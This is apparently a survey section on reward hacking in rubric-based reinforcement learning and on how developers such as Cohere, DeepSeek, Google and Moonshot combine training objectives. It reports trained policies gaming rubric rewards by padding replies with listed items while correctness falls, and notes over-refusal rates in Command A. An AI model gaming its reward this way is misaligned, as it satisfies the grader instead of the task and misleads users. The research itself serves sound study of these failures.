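Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, using rubrics that averaged about 26 criteria. Three stronger models then compared the policy trained with an accurate judge to the starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

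Although the rubrics had many criteria, about 90% of the weight was on criteria that a reply met by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria for being correct or leaving something out. After training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and omission fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The qualities that got worse were therefore ones the rubrics barely covered. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained each policy only once.

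Measuring the listed criteria more accurately reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points after training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, to 0.95 with the accurate one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the results of training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and testing it on a health benchmark. The score for covering each prompt's own checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The paper attributes much of the decline to the weighted sum.

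The incentive to name more items was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

When a reward sums its criteria, meeting an easy one adds as much as meeting a hard one with the same weight. The alternative is to group criteria and give credit only if the whole group is met. Suppose a group contains a correct judgement of urgency, which the policy gets right 10% of the time, and a reminder to drink water, and each is worth half of a total reward of 1. Always adding the reminder raises the average reward by 0.5 under a sum but by only 0.1 under grouping, because the reminder then counts only when the judgement is right.

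Changing the rule while keeping the same criteria recovered part of the loss:

| Reward | Held-out physician criteria | Checklist coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

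The choice of scalarisation therefore affects criteria that the reward doesn't contain, but even the best version recovered less than 40% of the loss. The effect also depends on the task. With a weighted sum, the score on held-out criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

### Fewer criteria, or better chosen ones

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, got better results by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion would not always earn reward. They measured quality on a separate benchmark with a stronger judge. In science, the score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak with full rubrics and 16.4 points when they dropped half the criteria. In medicine, the average score late in training was 28.2 with full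 rubrics and 30.1 with half the criteria dropped. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing in medicine from dropping half.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, dropping half the criteria at random removes all three only about one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

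Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, instead add criteria during training. They start with a single reward model. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent replies, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and can write a penalty for one of them. A judge then checks every reply against the current penalties, and each penalty that applies lowers the reply's reward by 0.5.

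They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on two tasks and evaluated it on outside benchmarks:

| Task | Reward model only: best | Reward model only: late average | With penalties: best | With penalties: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties made such habits rarer, but the most common ones persisted at low rates. In counselling, the penalties mostly improved how the policy communicated. By the end of training, it scored 1.14 points higher on avoiding communication problems specific to AI than it did without penalties, but only 0.19 points higher on clinical accuracy.

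This is the best evidence that adding measured criteria can protect unmeasured quality, and it resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy. Each penalty targets a fault that has just appeared, whereas a fixed rubric covers only the faults that someone anticipated. But the method can find only faults that a language model would detect in a small sample of replies, so it could easily miss a rare leak of private data.

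Adding a poor reward may even create a new weakness. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that a policy trained on several image rewards will tend to exploit the ones that predict human preferences least well. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward's accuracy among the best replies matters most. A new reward could therefore look accurate on ordinary replies and still mislead a well-trained policy.

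### Averaging reward models

A developer can train several reward models for the same criterion and combine their scores, so that a policy gains less by exploiting one model's flaws. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways of combining them. One uses the lowest score, and the other lowers the combined score when the models' scores differ. In reinforcement learning, both always reduced over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Adding a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance.

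Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network several output layers instead of training separate networks, and reports equally good results. Developers can also average the parameters of several reward models into one. *PIRA* (2025), which reviews these methods, says that parameter averaging is more stable when replies differ from those in the training data, and that ensembles are only partly robust.

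Combining models reduces only the errors they don't share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error by 40%, and no number of models reduces it by more than half. If all five models omit a criterion such as privacy, they share that error completely, and neither averaging their scores nor taking the lowest one corrects it.

The ensemble experiments could not have revealed this problem. Like *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and checked whether training against smaller reward models lowered the larger model's score. The 2022 paper acknowledges that this setup leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

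### Staying near the reference policy

A KL penalty discourages every change in behaviour, measured or not, so it is a rough way to leave omitted attributes alone. If privacy scores run from 0 to 10, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the average score changes by at most 10 · √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.02, that limit is 1 point. At a divergence of 2, it is 10 points, which is the full width of the scale and so guarantees nothing.

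A rare behaviour can change seriously even when the trained policy diverges only slightly from the starting model. For example, a divergence of 0.02 would allow leaks of private data to rise from 1% of replies to about 3.5%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that distance from the starting model gives only an upper bound on the error, and that the actual damage depends on which behaviours training can find.

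The penalty also holds back improvements. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a coefficient of 0.04 restored the score on the physicians' criteria only by keeping both of the policy's scores close to the untrained model's. This is much less favourable than the 2023 result for ensembles, where a small penalty did not reduce performance.

A developer could instead decide in advance how high the reward should go. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a procedure that trains several policies without a penalty and records the reward at which a trusted score stops improving for each. It then uses the most conservative of these values as the target reward for a policy that stays near the reference. The target protects a criterion only if the trusted score reflects it.

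### Audits that training does not use

Researchers found most of the declines in these experiments because they tracked a separate score that they did not use in training. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240 of 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to run, so they used it only every 20 steps.

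Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write replies, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without seeing the rubric. This gap tracked the stronger judges' rubric score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and indicated roughly when to stop training with a weak judge. But it would not have caught the losses outside the rubric, because with the accurate judge the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

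An audit in which a judge chooses the better reply overall can detect faults that nobody listed, but the result may depend heavily on the judge. In the science experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one language model chose the untrained policy's reply in 1.2% of comparisons and another chose it in 90.3%.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends deciding in advance what to do when independent evidence contradicts the training score. How often developers consult that evidence also matters. If they use an audit score to choose the best of a hundred checkpoints, they are optimising for the audit too, and need fresh prompts or a different judge to evaluate the chosen policy.

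## What developers report about released models

Companies that release models balance more objectives, at a larger scale, than most of the experiments do, and some describe their methods in technical reports. These reports are good evidence that a method worked well enough for the company to ship the resulting model, but weaker evidence that it was the best available, because companies rarely repeat a full training run with a rival method. Failures also tend to go unreported, so if ten companies tried merging and eight gave it up, the public record might contain only the two successes.

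### Command A

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, built the 111-billion-parameter Command A by averaging the parameters of specialised models. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere started from one instruction-following model and trained six experts, one each for code, maths, safety, multilingual tasks, answering from retrieved documents, and general tasks with long inputs. Cohere averaged the six, trained six new experts from the average using reinforcement learning and human preferences, and then averaged those.

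Cohere chose the merging coefficients by manual search. It raised an expert's coefficient if the merged model was weak in that expert's subject, and also tried small changes to the current coefficients. Raising a coefficient usually improved the expert's own subject, but the losses in other subjects were much harder to predict. More complex merging methods brought no significant improvement. The sections on merging do not give the coefficients.

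An exhaustive search would have been impractical. In steps of one tenth, there are 3,003 ways to set coefficients for six experts, and testing them all on the 500 metrics Cohere tracked would have meant about 1.5 million scores for each of the two merges. Cohere found that the bottleneck was evaluating merged models, not producing them. With so many metrics, one merge will rarely dominate another, so somebody has to decide which losses are acceptable.

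On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the best expert for each metric, and most metrics stayed within 2.5%. This is far better than the five-way merge of Llama-3.1-8B experts, which lost nearly half of the safety expert's refusals. Cohere took precautions that may explain some of the difference. It included some data from other subjects in every expert's training, and it left experts out of trial merges to find any that harmed the others. Even small differences in formatting between experts could harm the merge. The best maths experts sometimes made the merge worse, which fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that the best expert on its own may not be the best one to merge. A small average drop can still include a few serious losses, since the average would also fall by 1.8% if 18 of 500 metrics halved and the rest did not change.

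Large changes to the merging coefficients changed performance in a subject by only 2% to 3%. Cohere could therefore experiment with merging safely, but the coefficients gave it little control over the trade-off once it had trained the experts.

Cohere did not release the merged model as it stood. A few steps of supervised training brought many metrics up to or above the best expert's level, so averaging alone had left easy gains unclaimed. A longer "polishing" stage then trained the model on human preferences. People compared its replies with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after this stage, and Cohere counted ties as half a win:

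| Type of prompt | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% |

Command A is therefore evidence for averaging followed by more training. Cohere does not report a run that trains one policy on everything at once, so the results do not show whether averaging works better than that.

Cohere does disclose one weighting, from training the safety expert on preferences. It gave equal weight to a loss that taught safe behaviour from examples and a loss that taught helpfulness from comparisons, though the two losses may be on different scales.

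Cohere's Command A has two safety modes, which business customers can choose between through instructions placed before the conversation. In strict mode, the model avoids five sensitive subjects altogether, including self-harm and misinformation. In contextual mode, it can give factual information about them. Cohere plots how often models answer when they should against how often they refuse when they should, and reports that Command A is on the Pareto front in both modes.

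That front compares Command A with other companies' models, not with other settings of Command A. Cohere names three relevant rivals in contextual mode and two in strict mode. If scores were random and independent, a model would have a 52% chance of being undominated in a group of four and a 61% chance in a group of three, so being on the front is a modest achievement.

Without either mode, Cohere's own tables are less favourable to Command A. Qwen 2.5 72B, a rival model from Alibaba, gave safe replies 71.4% of the time, compared with 70.4% for Command A. On Cohere's internal test of harmless requests, Qwen wrongly refused 1.2% and Command A 7.1%. Qwen dominates Command A on these two measures. But a panel of language models that also considered the quality of safe replies preferred Qwen's replies only 32.4% of the time, so Qwen does not dominate when quality is included as a third criterion.

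### Specialists distilled into one model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for subjects such as maths, coding and instruction-following, each with its own rewards. It then combined them by on-policy distillation, using more than ten specialists as teachers for a single student model. The student writes replies, the teachers give their probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards theirs. This stage replaced the training on a mixture of rewards that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

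The student minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the teachers:

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ πᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, πᵢ is teacher i and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. If the weights add up to 1, the sum equals the student's divergence from a single policy plus a constant. That policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

Π πᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ

This is the product rule behind output mixing, although DeepSeek's account of the method does not include this derivation. In principle, distillation gives one network the behaviour that output mixing produces by running every expert. If training treats each token separately, the student learns the token-by-token approximation instead of the exact rule.

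Specialists would combine poorly if every prompt used the same weights. Suppose a maths question has two possible answers. The maths teacher gives the right one 90% of the time, and nine other teachers each give it 30% of the time. If all ten teachers have equal weight, the product rule gives the right answer only 37% of the time. DeepSeek writes that the student learns selectively from the teacher relevant to the task, but the weights in its formula do not depend on the prompt. It says that a teacher's relative importance typically determines its weight, and gives no values there.

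Three other technical reports from 2026 describe choosing a teacher by subject:

- *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists. Each training example goes to the specialist for its subject, and the task rewards play no part in this stage.
- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, with the divergence from the teachers as the entire training objective.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, one for reasoning and multi-step tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which one teaches the student.

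Choosing one teacher per task avoids most conflicts between teachers, because the same reply seldom has two teachers. Conflicts within a teacher's subject remain, so the second Beam expert still has to balance helpfulness against safety during its own training. A harmful request that arrives as a multi-step task could also be a problem, because the safety expert may not be the teacher for that task. The student would then have to apply what it learned about safety from conversations.

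DeepSeek claims that distillation avoids the loss of performance common when developers merge parameters or train on mixed rewards, but the section making this claim has no comparison. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) gives reason to doubt the claim, reporting that one study found merging parameters recovers most of the gains from multi-teacher distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) combines the two methods by merging specialists first and using the merged model as the student's starting point.

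Users of DeepSeek-V4 can choose among three reasoning modes, which trade speed for accuracy. DeepSeek trained different specialists for these modes, with different penalties on length, and then combined them in the student model. The modes do not let users change the balance among the teachers for different subjects.

### Gemma 3

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google trained models of 1 to 27 billion parameters by distillation from a large teacher, followed by reinforcement learning with improved versions of WARM and WARP. WARM averages the parameters of reward models, and WARP averages those of policies. Rame led the work on both methods, as well as on *Rewarded soups*.

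Gemma 3's rewards cover helpfulness, maths, coding, reasoning, instruction-following, multilingual ability and harmlessness. They come from human feedback, code execution and known answers to maths problems. Google's section on instruction tuning doesn't give the number of reward functions, their weights or the number of models averaged. It also doesn't state that the averaged policies had trained on different objectives. Gemma 3 therefore shows that averaging can be part of successful training, but it is not a test of rewarded soups.

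The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 89.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 2 at the same size, and 29.7% on a coding benchmark, compared with 20.4%. Its preliminary rating from blind comparisons by users was 118 points above Gemma 2's, which implies that it would win about 66% of direct comparisons. Averaging may have contributed to these gains, but Google also changed the architecture, the training data and other parts of training. A fairer test of averaging would compare Gemma 3 with a version trained the same way but without it.

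### Kimi K2

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) lists rewards for correct maths, code that passes its tests, following instructions and avoiding unsupported factual claims. For safety, a judge model marks each reply pass or fail.

Creative writing and open-ended questions have no answer key, so Kimi K2 itself compares pairs of its replies using written rubrics. Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. Two other rules forbid praising the user at the start of a reply and explaining why the reply is good. Moonshot's staff wrote more rubrics for particular kinds of prompt.

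In Moonshot's account, these rubrics have no fixed numerical weights. Some can be mandatory, but the model otherwise "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". The balance between clarity and fluency is therefore implicit in the judge's parameters, and it can shift during training because Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers. This makes the trade-off hard to inspect. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that an automated judge may give every criterion equal weight. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy similarly uses rubrics to judge replies to hard-to-check tasks.

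Moonshot acknowledges that the model may sometimes sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics reward direct answers and discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong". The rubrics have no criterion for expressing the right amount of uncertainty, and they partly penalise it. Moonshot suggests that later versions could handle uncertainty better, but does not measure the problem in its discussion of the rubrics.

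Moonshot also sets a length limit for each type of task and penalises replies that exceed it. It says this makes the model much more token-efficient, but gives no figures in that section. The finished model did well on public tests. For example, it scored 89.8% on IFEval and ranked fifth in July 2025 on a leaderboard based on users' blind votes. Those results cannot separate the effect of the rubrics from those of the other rewards, the training data or the model's size.

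### One trade-off or a short menu

The four companies combine objectives differently, but each makes most of the trade-offs itself. The table summarises the post-training sections of their reports.

| Model | Main method | Number combined | How the company sets the balance | Choice for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | Parameter averaging at two stages, then more training | Six experts at each stage | Manual search over coefficients | Two safety modes for business customers |
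| Gemma 3 | Reinforcement learning with averaged reward models and policies | Not stated | Not stated | None described |
| Kimi K2 | Reinforcement learning on task rewards and rubrics | Several task rewards and at least five rubrics | Written rubrics, which the model weighs | None described |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Distillation from specialists | More than ten teachers | Weights based on "relative importance" | Three reasoning modes |

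None of these developers reports training a front of policies under different weights for users to choose from. The modes in Command A and DeepSeek-V4 are closer to the small portfolio that Kim and colleagues propose than to the continuous control that Lee and colleagues built. By offering only two or three modes, a company can test each one thoroughly, which it could not do for every possible weighting on 500 metrics. It can also keep users from selecting a setting it considers unsafe.

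Users cannot revisit the company's choice, which is the drawback Rame and colleagues object to. All four companies released their models' parameters, so outsiders can at least fine-tune them further, but they cannot revisit the decisions behind a merge with the finished model alone. To try another balance of Command A's experts, an outsider would need the six separate experts, and to know Cohere's own balance, they would also need the coefficients it used.
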